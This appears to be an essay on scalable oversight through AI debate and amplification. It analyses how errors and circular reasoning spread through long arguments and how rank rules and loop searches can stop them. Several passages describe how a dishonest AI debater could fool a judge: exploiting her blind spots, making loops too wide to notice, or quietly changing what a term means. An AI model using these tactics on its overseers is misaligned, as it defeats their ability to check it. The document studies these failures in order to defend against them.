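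The result might not be a draw, either. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Demski imagines a debate about the sum of a list. The first player says 92 and gives no reasons. The second says 91, because the first half comes to 50 and the second half to 41. The first player calls this a lie and points out that there isn't enough time to add up the list, so the judge will have to go by whom she trusts. The first player chose its answer first and could have picked the right one, so she has reason to trust it more, and it wins without having supported its answer.

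Demski meant this partly as a joke, but it shows that a judge who has to choose between two unfinished arguments will choose on some other basis. In the replies to the same post, Christiano said that an unresolved conflict should count for less as time runs out, and for nothing once no time is left. This produces a stalemate only if the judge is willing to say she doesn't know, and the scoring doesn't reward a player for having the last word or for taking the debate deeper without result.

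The hope for short debates has more theoretical support. The critic was referring to an analogy with PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the time needed grows exponentially. Irving and colleagues showed that, with optimal play, a debate of polynomial length can settle any such problem.

*Debate is efficient with your time* makes the judge's share smaller still. Suppose the question is what a large logic circuit outputs. One player writes down the value at every gate, the other points to a gate it says is wrong, and the judge checks that gate against its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, she reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 33 for a circuit of about a billion gates. The first player still has to write about a billion values. The paper's measure counts only what the judge reads,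 not the length of the transcript, which the players fix in advance.

The larger difficulty is that a circuit is well-founded by construction. It is finite, has no loops, and ends in input bits that the judge can read. If its output is wrong, some gate must be wrong, and the other player can point to it. In the chain from 2 + 2 = 5 upwards, no step is wrong, so the other player has nothing to point to. These results therefore support the hope for questions that already have the form of a finite computation. They don't show how many of the questions people want to ask an AI system have that form.

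In practice, judges also have little time. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes trials with short but tricky physics problems, where the goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time. The judges had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, which is enough for perhaps two or three thousand words. Even if most important questions have arguments that are short by the standards of complexity theory, many of those arguments could be far too long for a judge to check in ten minutes.

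Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Demski's post, suggested avoiding the problem by using debate only for questions where a human can follow the full explanation. An AI system limited to these questions could still be very useful, because it might find the answers much faster than all of humanity could. The opponent's role would be to catch ordinary lies. This seems right, but debate could then no longer be used to judge arguments too large for anyone to read, which was the main attraction of the PSPACE analogy.

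The remaining hope was that an honest player could beat an overlong argument by warning the judge that there isn't enough time to finish. This works well when either player has a short argument. If Player 2 gives the warning in the dispute about 2 + 2, Player 1 can refute it by reaching 0 + 4 in two steps. If neither side can finish, the warning is true, and the judge should believe neither answer.

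But for the dishonest player to lose, as the critic hoped, the judge has to reward whoever gives the warning. She can't tell whether an honest player is giving it because the other side's chain never ends, or a dishonest player is giving it because the other side is right but needs more time. Under this rule, a player with a sound eleven-step argument would lose a ten-step debate to an opponent who offered no answer and only said, correctly, that ten steps were not enough.

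## How does uncertainty pass up a chain of claims?

An argument that ends in leaves and is short enough for a judge to check can still be wrong because a person or AI system made a mistake along the way. Each mistake may be unlikely, but a long argument leaves many chances to make one.

### Adding up small errors

The argument that eight numbers sum to 110 had fifteen claims. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of containing an uncaught error, independently of the others. The chance that the first two claims are both right is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that all fifteen are right is 0.99^15, or about 86%. So about one such argument in seven contains an error.

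In general, if an argument has n steps and each goes wrong with an independent chance e, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this comes to 63%. A thousand steps with an error chance of 0.1% each also give about 63%, because for small e the result depends almost entirely on n × e.

Errors are rarely independent, but even when they aren't, if each of n steps has a chance e of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is at most ne. Suppose there are 10,000 arguments of 20 steps each, with e = 0.001. Each step is wrong in about 10 of the arguments. If no two errors fall in the same argument, about 200 arguments contain an error, which is 2%, or 20 × 0.001. If some arguments contain several errors, fewer arguments are affected. This limit is useful only when ne is small. For 100 steps with a 1% chance of error each, the limit is 100%, which gives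 the judge no information.

Even a shallow argument can be unsafe if it contains many claims. Suppose every claim above the leaves rests on three others and the depth is five. The argument then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 claims, and with e = 0.001 the chance of at least one error is about 31%. A single chain of the same depth has only six claims, and the chance is about 0.6%.

Making an argument shallower doesn't reduce the risk of error if the number of claims stays the same. Adding the eight numbers with a running total gives a deeper argument than halving the list, but both versions have fifteen claims and the same 14% risk. Halving a list of about a million numbers gives a shallow argument with about two million claims. Even if each claim has only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 88%.

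Debate can limit this problem because the judge follows only one path through the tree of 364 claims. She looks at no more than six claims on the way down, along with the claims offered beside them. If the debaters are perfect and she makes mistakes at random, only the few steps she checks can go wrong. But she may also have fixed blind spots, such as a kind of graph she always misreads. A dishonest opponent who knows about them can steer the debate to a claim she will misjudge. One such claim anywhere in the tree is enough, so the risk of error again depends on all 364 claims.

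### Errors that don't reach the top

The formula gives the chance of an error somewhere in the argument, which can be much higher than the chance that the conclusion is false. Suppose the claim is only that the eight numbers sum to more than 100. If somebody misreads the 4 as a 9, the total changes from 110 to 115 and the claim is still true, but misreading the 31 as 13 gives a total of 92 and makes the claim false. The entries only have to be roughly right for the conclusion to hold, which is also the idea behind the stability condition in recent debate protocols. Other steps may not matter at all, such as a false lemma that the rest of a proof never uses.

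A claim's uncertainty also depends on whether it needs all of its supports or only one. If it needs a hundred steps, each with a 1% chance of error, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. If the same hundred steps form two separate arguments of fifty steps, either of which would establish the claim, each argument has about a 39% chance of containing an error, but the chance that both do is only about 16%. The same number of steps therefore supports the claim much better.

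That figure of 16% assumes that the two arguments fail independently. If both rely on the same faulty reference book, the second adds little, and the chance that both fail could be as high as 39%. Within a single argument whose steps are all necessary, shared errors instead lower the chance that any step is wrong. If the errors always occur together, that chance is only e, although when one step is wrong, they all are.

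The benefit of repeated checks also depends on errors being independent. Suppose three people check each step, each with an independent probability e of being wrong, and the judge accepts the majority view. The majority is wrong if at least two of them are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or 3e² − 2e³. With e = 0.01, this is about 0.0003. The chance of an error in a hundred steps falls from 63% to about 3%, for three times the work.

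### Three copies and a vote

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a version of this for AI systems, called *reliability amplification*. It is meant to offset a side effect of ordinary amplification. Combining many answers from a weak model can give a better answer than the model could alone, but it also creates more chances to fail. If one answer in a hundred is bad and a combination needs ten good ones, the combination is bad almost 10% of the time.

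Three copies of the model discuss a problem and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If all three copies are trustworthy, so is the result. If two are bad, the scheme fails, but the probability of this is only about 3e², where e is the chance that any one copy is bad. If just one is bad, picking a proposal at random would make the scheme no more reliable than a single copy, so the two good copies have to be at least somewhat better than chance at recognizing good proposals.

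The plan is to alternate the two kinds of amplification, and whether this works depends on the starting error rate. Take a simplified version in which each round combines ten answers, all of them necessary, and then takes a majority vote among three independent results:

| Error rate at the start | After combining ten answers | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
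| 2.6% | 23% | 13% |

A model that starts with a 0.1% error rate becomes more reliable with every round, but one that starts at 1% becomes less reliable, as the last two rows show, because the vote removes fewer errors than combining adds. The break-even error rate is about a third of a percent. Christiano hoped that some combination of the two steps would increase both capability and reliability, and thought this plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

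The arithmetic also makes voting look easier than it is. When a computer repeats a calculation three times, the correct runs all give the same answer, but an AI system giving advice may have many acceptable answers. In Christiano's example, each copy chooses at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers can't recognize each other's as good, there may be no way to get the error rate below 1%. The copies also need roughly equal abilities. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could tilt the choice between its proposal and theirs towards the one with a flaw they can't see.

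A reader of the proposal pointed out that the scheme assumes the model has a small chance of failing on each question, when it might fail on some questions nearly every time. Voting makes a wrong answer to those questions more likely. If three copies are each wrong with probability 60%, independently of one another, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time. Voting also doesn't help when all the copies make the same mistake.

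### What training ends up rewarding

In amplification and market making, errors can also affect what the model learns. The commenter on *AI safety via market making* who worried about long recursions concluded that the correct answer is "not necessarily rewarded".

Small error rates for individual claims can add up to a large one for the final answer. Suppose the model learns to add a list of numbers by repeatedly splitting it in half, and each claim in the tree has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error. A list of 32 numbers needs 63 claims, so the total is error-free about 53% of the time. That falls to 28% for 64 numbers and 8% for 128. If we ignore errors that cancel out, a model that always gave the right total for 64 numbers would disagree with its training target in nearly three cases out of four.

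The model may still learn the right answer. If the errors are random, the false totals will be scattered over many numbers, and the right total may still be the most common target. Training on many examples can then work like a vote. But if the model misreads the same entry every time, the same false total will keep turning up, and training will reinforce it.

Christiano noted that training by reward is less fragile in one respect than training a model to imitate an overseer. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the overseer's judgment fails 1% of the time, the average reward for any action changes by at most 0.01, so a terrible action still scores far below a good one. But this protection weakens as the failure rate rises, so a long recursion can eliminate it.

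The commenter on market making wanted a guarantee of a reasonable training signal for some class of problems. Hubinger replied that his induction provides one, at least in the limit of arbitrarily large amounts of training data. In that limit, the predictor makes no mistakes about short lists, so none pass up to longer ones. With any real amount of data, some mistakes remain, and the induction doesn't show how fast they grow as the lists get longer.

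### An endless chain with a definite answer

If a chain of necessary steps never ended, (1 − e)^n would shrink to zero. In 1929, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis used similar reasoning to argue that every chain of probable claims must stop at something certain. He argued that if one claim is probable because of a second, which is only probable because of a third, and so on without end, then the first claim's probability is a product of endlessly many numbers below 1, and so would be zero.

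Hans Reichenbach, another philosopher, replied that Lewis had left out part of the calculation. A claim can be true even if its support is false. Let a be the probability of the claim if its support is true, and b its probability if the support is false. Then

P(claim) = a × P(support) + b × (1 − P(support)) = b + (a − b) × P(support).

Lewis had kept only the part containing a. He would be right if b were always zero, meaning that each claim was certain to be false without its support.

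Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson worked out what follows for endless chains. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* describes one of their examples, in which a colony of bacteria has ancestors going back forever. A bacterium is very likely to carry a mutation if its mother did and very unlikely to carry it otherwise. They ask how likely a particular bacterium is to have the mutation if nobody has tested any of its ancestors.

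Suppose a is 0.99 and b is 0.04, so a − b is 0.95. The probability for the bacterium is 0.04 + 0.95 × the probability for its mother. The mother's probability is in turn 0.04 + 0.95 × the grandmother's, and so on. Putting each line into the one before gives

0.04 + 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.95² + 0.04 × 0.95³ + …

The terms shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, b/(1 − a + b), which here is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. So the chain gives a definite probability even though it has no first ancestor.

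By the same formula, changing the probability for an ancestor n generations back changes the probability for the bacterium by 0.95^n times as much. For an ancestor fifty generations back, this factor is about 8%. The bacterium's probability of having the mutation is about 82% if that ancestor certainly had it and about 74% if it certainly didn't. The further away a starting point is, the less it matters, and in an endless chain it doesn't matter at all. Peijnenburg and Atkinson call this "fading foundations".

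This answers Lewis, and it also shows why the formula for the chance of at least one error can mislead. In a long line of bacteria, some ancestor almost certainly lacked the mutation, yet the last bacterium probably has it.

### Why this doesn't help the judge

At first this seems to be good news for oversight. If distant supports hardly matter, a judge could follow a chain for fifty steps, ignore whatever lies below, and still have a good idea of how probable the top claim is. But she can do this only if she already knows a and b, and the result is very sensitive to them:

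| a | b | Probability of the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

A judge who thinks that b is 0.04 when it is 0.001 will be 80% confident of something with a probability of 9%. In the laboratory, researchers could estimate both numbers by testing many mothers and daughters. In an argument about whether a plan is safe, b is the chance that a claim is true when the reason given for it is false. An AI system that wanted the judge to accept the claim could tell her that b is large. She would need evidence for that number and, if the links in the chain differ, for a separate pair of numbers at each link.

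*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* makes a related objection to the philosophical claim. It argues that somebody who knows a and b can calculate the probability of the mutation in a few ordinary steps, so the belief is justified by that knowledge rather than by an endless series of beliefs about ancestors. The knowledge of a and b could itself rest on basic beliefs, such as laboratory observations. If so, the example is compatible with *foundationalism*, the view that every successful line of justification starts from beliefs that don't need support from other beliefs.

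The paper also considers a person who actually tries to justify the belief one ancestor at a time. She believes the bacterium has the mutation because its mother had it, believes the mother had it because the grandmother did, and so on. Each belief rests on another that needs just as much support. The conditional probabilities entail a definite answer, but this doesn't help her because she hasn't based her belief on them. This seems right, and it carries over to decomposed oversight. The statements about a and b are the leaves of the argument, and a judge who can't check them is no better off than before.

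For many of the chains that worried Demski, even knowing a and b wouldn't help. In the argument that 2 + 2 is 5 because 2 + 3 is 6, each claim is true exactly when the next one is, so a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula reduces to P(claim) = P(support). The influence of a distant claim is then 1^n, which never fades, and b/(1 − a + b) becomes 0/0, so the probability is undetermined.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson recognize this exception, and it extends to chains whose links only come close to equivalence. If a − b is 1 − 1/4 at the first link, 1 − 1/9 at the next, then 1 − 1/16, and so on, at least half of the ground's influence survives however long the chain becomes. The ground's influence disappears when each link leaves enough chance that a claim is true or false regardless of the claim below it. In a careful deductive argument, a − b stays very close to 1 at each link, so the conclusion still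 depends on the leaves, however far away they are.

### Reasons without end

*Infinitism* is the view that an endless, non-repeating series of reasons can justify a belief. Peter Klein defends a stronger form, in which nothing else can. Infinitists are motivated by the thought that it seems arbitrary to stop at some belief and say that it needs no reason. Klein requires a person to give only as many reasons as the situation calls for, but a further reason has to be available whenever someone asks. He thinks justification belongs to the series as a whole and grows as the person gives more of the reasons in it, rather than starting at the bottom and travelling upwards.

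Klein's theory is about what makes a belief justified, but a judge has to tell whether a belief is justified. Player 2, defending 2 + 2 = 5, can answer every challenge with another claim. An infinitist could reply that 2 + 3 = 6 is false and so isn't a good reason for anything, but the judge in that example has no way to tell that it is false.

### Reasons that hold each other up

*Coherentism* holds that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, so mutual support isn't a defect. Suppose two witnesses who have never met both say that a red van with a broken left headlight left the scene. Either witness might be unreliable alone, but together they are much more convincing, and each account gives a reason to believe the other. A coherentist would say it is a mistake to ask which account comes first, because the support comes from the whole pattern. Much ordinary knowledge works this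 way. In a solved crossword, for example, each answer is more credible because of the letters it shares with others.

The witnesses' agreement is evidence because they could easily have disagreed. If one had copied the other's statement, their agreement would not be evidence. The two claims in the loop about 8 − 5 are like the copied statement, because the algebra gives a matching answer from any starting point. So coherence among an AI system's answers can be evidence for them, but only to the extent that the judge has reason to think false answers would have contradicted each other.

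The philosopher William Alston offered a different defense of circular support. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) examines his work in detail. Alston asked how a person could justify her belief that her senses are reliable. She could argue from their track record that her senses told her many things in the past, those things were true, and so her senses are probably reliable. Unlike the loop about 8 − 5, this argument doesn't include its conclusion among its premises. But she had to use her senses to find out that those things were true, which Alston calls *epistemic circularity*.

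Alston nevertheless thought that such an argument could justify its conclusion. He held that a belief based on perception is justified if perception is in fact an adequate ground for it and nothing outweighs that ground. The person doesn't have to establish first that perception is reliable. If she did, she could never begin, because he thought every available argument for the reliability of perception relies on perception somewhere. So she can reason from justified premises to a justified belief about her senses that she wasn't justified in holding before.

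Alston came to see serious limits in this argument, and Lynch and Silva develop those limits further. The argument works if perception is reliable, but someone who wants to know whether it is reliable can't find out from the argument. Nor can the argument rationally persuade someone who doubts perception, because she has no reason of her own to accept the premises. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high has a perfect track record if its owner checks it only against its own earlier readings.

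These limits matter for oversight because the overseer is in the position of the doubter. Suppose a model has answered a thousand hard questions, and a human asks the same model which answers were right. The model marks 990 as right. If the model is reliable, this may be a good track record, but an unreliable model could produce the same one.

### Counting the same evidence three times

Circular support can also distort a judge's confidence when the argument starts from genuine evidence. Suppose a claim has even odds, 1 to 1, and the judge receives a report that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The report's *likelihood ratio* is 3, so she multiplies the odds by 3 and gets 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. If she receives the same report twice more in different words and treats each version as new evidence, she multiplies by 3 two more times and gets 27 to 1,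 or about 96%, even though the repeats gave her no new information.

*Loopy belief propagation* has the same fault. Belief propagation is a standard algorithm for calculating probabilities in a graph of connected claims. It passes messages along the connections, each summarizing what the evidence on one side implies for the claim on the other. A message leaves out anything that came from the claim receiving it, so evidence can't go straight back. In a tree this gives exactly the right probabilities, because there is only one route between any two claims. Exact methods can be too slow for a large graph with loops, so people often use belief propagation anyway, and this is called loopy belief propagation.

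For example, three claims, A, B and C, might be connected in a triangle. They start at even odds and are either all true or all false. The only evidence is a report about A with a likelihood ratio of 3, so the correct odds for each claim are 3 to 1. The algorithm sends this evidence from A to B to C and back to A, and also the other way round the triangle. The rule against bouncing doesn't stop this, because no message goes straight back to the claim it came from.

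When both messages have returned, the algorithm finds the odds for A by multiplying the 3 from the report itself, the 3 from B and the 3 from C, which gives 27 to 1. On the next trip round, each returning message has grown to 9, so the odds become 3 × 9 × 9, or 243 to 1. If the algorithm keeps going, it approaches certainty based on one weak report.

Weaker connections stop the runaway growth but not the double counting. If each connection favors agreement between its two claims by 9 to 1 instead of requiring it, the messages lose some of their strength at every step and soon settle down. The correct odds for A are still 3 to 1, because B and C have no evidence of their own, but the algorithm settles at about 15 to 1. A judge who saw the numbers stop changing might take this as a sign that they were right.

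A judge can make the same mistake without any circular argument. Suppose a claim rests on two articles that both rest on one experiment with a likelihood ratio of 3. The argument graph is a DAG and every path ends in a leaf, so the argument is well-founded. If the judge treats the articles as independent, she gets 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. To avoid this, she has to know both how strong each piece of support is and where it came from.

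## How can loops be prevented or found?

A judge who tracks where support comes from can also stop a claim from supporting itself. She can restrict in advance which claims may support which others, or search the argument for loops afterwards.

### Numbers that must go down

The simplest restriction is the *rank rule*. Every claim carries a whole number, its rank, which can't be below zero. Every subclaim offered in its support must carry a smaller one. The proof that this excludes loops and endless chains takes two lines:

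- Around a loop, the ranks would fall at every step and still return to where they began, so some number would be smaller than itself.
- Only r whole numbers lie below r, so a chain that starts at rank r has at most r steps.

Ranks block the loop in which 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8 supported each other. If the first claim has rank 6, the second must have rank 5 or lower to support it, so the first is too high to support the second. Ranks also stop the endless defense of 2 + 2 = 5. If that claim has rank 10, the debater can take at most ten steps before having to defend 2 + 12 = 15 at rank 0, where there is no lower-ranked claim to cite.

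The judge must then reject any claim of rank 0 that she can't check herself. Falling numbers do little without this rule. In the chain of people who turned 100 + 100 into 150, the budget fell from 3 to 2 to 1, but the last person could still guess.

The rule burdens an honest debater very little. In a finite argument without loops, the debater can rank each claim by the number of steps on the longest path below it. These ranks always fall from a claim to its parts, so the rule excludes no such argument.

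Programmers have used this idea since 1949. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces a talk Alan Turing gave in Cambridge that year on how to check a computer program. Turing started with a sum of five four-digit numbers. Someone who has only the total must check the whole sum at one sitting, because of the carries. If she also has the total of each column, she can check the columns separately and finish with one small addition. Turing wanted programmers to supply similar intermediate claims about the state of the machine, which a checker could verify in any order.

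A program that passes all these checks might still run forever. Turing therefore asked the programmer for a quantity that keeps decreasing and vanishes when the machine stops. His example was a routine that computed the factorial of n by repeated addition, using one loop of instructions inside another. The quantity was

2^80 (n − r) + 2^40 (r − s) + k,

where r and s count the passes through the outer and inner loops, and k depends on the current place in the routine. When a new pass through the outer loop begins, the middle term grows, but the first term falls by far more.

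Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made this a general method. If every command lowers the quantity, the program must stop. Floyd pointed out that this proves "a global property of a flowchart, by local arguments". Ranks are attractive for oversight for the same reason. Each checker only has to confirm that the numbers fall at her own step, so nobody has to see the whole argument to know that it has no loops.

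### A rank that fits the budget

A chain that must end can still be too long for a judge to follow. A rank of 1,048,576, for example, permits more than a million steps. A judge who can follow only ten steps must therefore also require the top claim's rank to be at most ten. Turing had noticed this connection between rank and length, saying that if the decreasing quantity was an upper bound on the time remaining, the checker could also estimate the running time.

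The bound can be very loose, though. For n = 10, Turing's quantity starts at about 10^25, although the routine needs only 45 additions. Filliâtre's modern version for the program verifier Why3, *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, uses n − r for the outer loop. A debater who sums 1,048,576 numbers by halving the list can similarly choose between two valid ranks. The length of the list would exceed almost any judge's budget, while the number of halvings left starts at 20.

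Floyd also allowed ranks made of several numbers, compared in dictionary order, so that later numbers matter only when the earlier ones tie. These ranks are often easier to find, but they don't limit the length of a chain. For example, the rank (1, 0) can drop to (0, 1,000,000), which allows a million more steps. A single whole number is safer for a judge with a fixed budget.

### How a proof assistant does it

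Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Definitions in Lean can be *recursive*, meaning that they refer to themselves. According to *Recursive Definitions* in The Lean Language Reference, allowing these without restriction would make Lean's logic inconsistent, because users could prove a proposition by citing that same proposition. Banning them would make Lean far less useful, so Lean requires a justification for each one.

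Usually this means showing that something gets smaller each time the definition refers to itself. The Lean community's *The equation compiler and WellFoundedRelation* gives the greatest common divisor as an example. The definition replaces the pair m and n with the remainder of n divided by m, followed by m. Starting from 12 and 18, the pair becomes 6 and 12, then 0 and 6. Once the first number is 0, the second number is the answer, in this case 6. The first number always gets smaller because a remainder is smaller than the divisor.

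Lean looks for such a quantity automatically, but it can miss one. The Lean Language Reference gives two equivalent versions of a function that counts down from n to zero. Lean accepts the version that describes n as "some number plus one" but rejects the version that tests whether n is zero and then subtracts one. A slight change to how the test is written lets Lean find the proof. When the search fails, users can supply the decreasing quantity and the proof themselves.

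They can also mark a definition as *unsafe*, which lifts the restriction. Every definition that refers to it must then carry the same mark. An overseer could similarly keep unranked claims in the argument but label them and everything that rests on them.

Lean shows that a strict rule against circularity can still allow a great deal of useful reasoning. But Lean uses a formal language, in which software can recognize that n is a part of n + 1. Claims in English rarely contain their supporting claims so obviously.

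### Can a person impose an order?

Hubinger and the critic disagreed about this in the comments on *AI safety via market making*. Hubinger thought it was possible in theory for any computable claim, and a program that works out the answer illustrates why. The machine's state after step 500 depends on its state after step 499, and so on back to the input. No step depends on a later one, so the step number can serve as a rank.

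The critic doubted that people could do this in practice, because it often wouldn't be clear which case was simpler. He or she compared Hubinger's claim to saying that a human could in theory provide a perfect reward that captures everything she wants.

The critic seems right about the practical point. The argument from programs only helps someone who already knows a program that answers her question, and nobody has one for deciding whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Even with such a program, the ranks the argument supplies may be as large as the program's running time.

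The rank rule doesn't require the human judge to know which of two claims is simpler. The AI system can choose the ranks, and the judge only has to compare them. In the loop about voters and open debate, the system could give the claim about voters rank 5 and the claim about debate rank 4, or the reverse. Either way, the lower-ranked claim needs support from something other than the higher-ranked one.

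The order doesn't have to be based on size, either. In the transit example, forecasts of construction costs could depend on the accounts of finished projects, and those accounts could depend only on invoices.

This helps most in debate, where the AI systems find the pieces. A person in HCH or amplification has to pick her subquestions herself, so she needs some idea of which ones are easier. In market making, the two halves of a loop can appear in different transcripts, so somebody would have to keep a record of every question's rank.

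Ordering claims so that each can rest only on earlier ones also has a drawback when claims support each other. In a crossword, for example, only one of two crossing answers could count as evidence for the other. The judge could treat the whole grid as a single claim that rests on all the clues, but then she would have a bigger claim to check.

### Searching a finished graph

If the overseer has imposed no order, she can look for loops afterwards. If the whole argument graph is written down, a program can find them by *depth-first search*. It starts at the top claim and follows the arrows one at a time, marking each claim on its current path as open. When it has followed every arrow from a claim, it marks that claim as closed and returns to the previous one. If an arrow leads to a claim that is still open, the program has found a loop. Two claims can share a support without forming a loop,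 so an arrow to a closed claim is harmless.

The program visits each claim once and follows each arrow once, so its running time is proportional to the number of claims plus the number of arrows. Repeatedly halving a list of 1,048,576 numbers until each piece is a single number produces 2,097,151 claims and 2,097,150 arrows. The search then takes about four million steps, which a computer can do quickly.

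Lean does something similar when a user writes a block of definitions that may refer to one another. It finds the groups that do, then processes them in order of dependency. This works because the block is finite and every definition has its own name.

In decomposed oversight, the full argument is often not available to search for loops. An HCH tree of more than a billion people is too large to write out. In amplification, there may be no graph to search, because the trained model gives its answer in one step. A judge can still compare each new claim on a single path with the claims above it, but she will miss loops elsewhere.

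### The same claim in other words

A search for loops also has to recognize a claim that returns in different words. Paglieri (2007), in *Commentary on Cuonzo*, repeats an example from the argumentation theorist Erik Krabbe, in which a dictionary defines "rapid" as "fast", "fast" as "quick" and "quick" as "rapid". A system that swapped such words could go round a loop many times without repeating a sentence, and a program that compares only the text would classify each claim as new.

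Comparing claims by meaning instead of wording can flag loops where there are none. The claims 8 − 5 = 3 and 3 + 5 = 8 are equivalent, but the second can be good support for the first if the judge can check it by counting. A program that treated all equivalent claims as the same would wrongly report loops in many sound algebraic proofs. It needs a standard stricter than equivalence but looser than identical wording, and it isn't obvious what that standard should be.

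Even a fairly accurate program would raise many false alarms, because it has to compare every pair of claims. A path of 20 claims has 190 pairs. If the program wrongly matches one pair in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, it will find a false loop in about 17% of sound paths. The graph for the long list has about 2.2 trillion pairs, so the same error rate would produce about two billion false matches.

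The rank rule works better against paraphrase. A debater might reword a claim and give it a lower rank than the original without being caught, but after enough rewordings the debater has to defend the claim at rank 0, where the judge accepts only what she can check.

Finding no loop is also weaker evidence than it seems. Paglieri discusses a case from a paper by Margaret Cuonzo, in which Smith counts as an expert because Jones, an expert, says so, and Jones counts as one because Smith says so. The loop disappears if both arguments start instead from the premise that Smith and Jones know each other's work well, but the two could still be vouching for each other as a favor.

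### Telling each checker what came before

Neither of the arguments about Smith and Jones is circular by itself. If one committee reads Jones's letter about Smith and another reads Smith's letter about Jones, neither committee has grounds to object. The chain of people in HCH who turned 100 + 100 into 150 failed for the same reason.

An obvious remedy is to send each person the whole path of questions that led to hers. The third person in that chain would then see that someone above had already asked for 100 + 100. At 50 words per claim, a person 20 steps down has only 1,000 words of context to read, but a person 1,000 steps down has 50,000, about the length of a short novel.

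The added reading is larger for a whole tree. Suppose every claim rests on two others and the tree is 20 steps deep. The average claim then has about 19 claims above it, so passing down the path multiplies the total reading by about 20, from roughly 105 million words to more than two billion.

Passing down the path also makes it harder to reuse answers. Suppose a top claim sits above 20 layers of two claims each, and every claim rests on both claims in the next layer. A model that sees only the claim has to learn 41 answers. If it also sees the path, each claim becomes a different question for every path that leads to it, which makes more than two million questions.

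Showing checkers the earlier claims may also have drawbacks that are harder to measure. A checker who knows which conclusion her answer will support may be less impartial. A system could also put persuasive material in the earlier claims, which every later checker would read. A rank avoids most of these problems because it is a single number, but it doesn't show the checker what the earlier claims were.

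Paglieri argues that because people have limited time and cognitive ability, they can treat an argument as non-circular for practical purposes if any loop in it is too wide to find by careful scrutiny. This is sensible advice for people who argue in good faith, but it is much riskier for overseeing an AI system, which could learn to make its loops slightly wider than the judge can see.

### The same word with different meanings

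*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault, in which a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims. This would make an invalid argument look valid. The paper lists this among the problems for its safety case, which relies on training by debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

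For example, a debater might claim that a new model is ready for release because the model is robust and robust models are ready for release. In the first subclaim, "robust" means the model gives the same answer when someone rewords a question. In the second, it means a model withstands deliberate attacks. Both subclaims may be true in their own sense, so a judge who sees only one leaf has no reason to suspect a problem. The argument has no loop and every path ends in a leaf, so neither ranks nor a loop search would reveal the change in meaning.

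Checking more leaves might not help. Buhl and colleagues worry that if judges see only the leaves, the inconsistency could survive even in an ideal process that develops every possible argument and has judges examine every path.

They note that *cross-examination* avoids this problem by letting a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. The debater could ask the copy what "robust" meant in the first subclaim and show the judge that the answer doesn't fit the second. Their sketch uses prover-estimator debate as its example, in which one system proposes subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. It lacks this protection, but they hope that future schemes can combine it with cross-examination.

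Sending a short list of definitions down the tree would also help, and would add much less text than sending the whole path. But the list only covers terms that somebody thought to define.

### Building up from the leaves

A judge can also leave loops in the argument without counting them as support. She first accepts the leaves she has checked and found true. She then accepts every claim that follows from subclaims she has already accepted, and repeats this step until she can add no more claims. The remaining claims are unsupported, though they may still be true.

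A reader who knows none of the three words in Krabbe's dictionary can't learn any of them from it, but one who already knows "fast" can learn "rapid" and then "quick". The definitions form the same loop for both readers, but "fast" is a leaf for the second because that reader doesn't need it defined.

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung formalized this idea for arguments that attack one another. In his framework, an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second, not that it needs the second as support. An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set S if each of its attackers is attacked by some member of S. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. The *grounded extension* is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. With finitely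 many arguments, one can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly until the set stops changing.

Suppose a city wants to know what a new tram depot will cost, and hears four arguments:

- A: The land register shows that the city already owns the site.
- B: The engineer left out the cost of buying the site, so her estimate is useless.
- C: The engineer estimates $40 million, so the contractor's figure is wrong.
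- D: The contractor estimates $60 million, so the engineer's figure is wrong.

A attacks B, B attacks C, and C and D attack each other. In the first round, only A is accepted, because nothing attacks it. In the second round, A defends C against B, but no accepted argument defends C against D or D against C, so the process stops with only A accepted. The city knows that B fails, but it has no reason yet to prefer either estimate.

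The two larger fixed points are A with C and A with D. Each set can answer every attack on its members, and Dung says a *credulous* reasoner could adopt either. Hubinger warned about this situation, where whatever selects the fixed point has power over the result. The grounded extension is always the smallest fixed point, so nobody gets to choose. If someone found an arithmetic mistake in the contractor's estimate, and nothing attacked that finding, the second round would accept C as well.

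Dung also proved that if no sequence of attacks goes on forever, only one fixed point can defend itself in this way. A loop counts as an endless sequence, because one can keep going round it. Giving every argument a higher rank than its attackers would therefore remove the ambiguity.

Dung's method needs one change before an overseer can use it to score support, because it accepts any argument that nothing attacks, even a false one. Dstl's *dung framework*, a guide from a British government defense laboratory, explains that argumentation is about consistency rather than truth. The overseer can make this change by giving each claim a standing objection for every subclaim it needs, on the grounds that the subclaim is unsupported. Only the subclaim itself attacks that objection. She also gives each leaf she hasn't confirmed an objection that nothing attacks.

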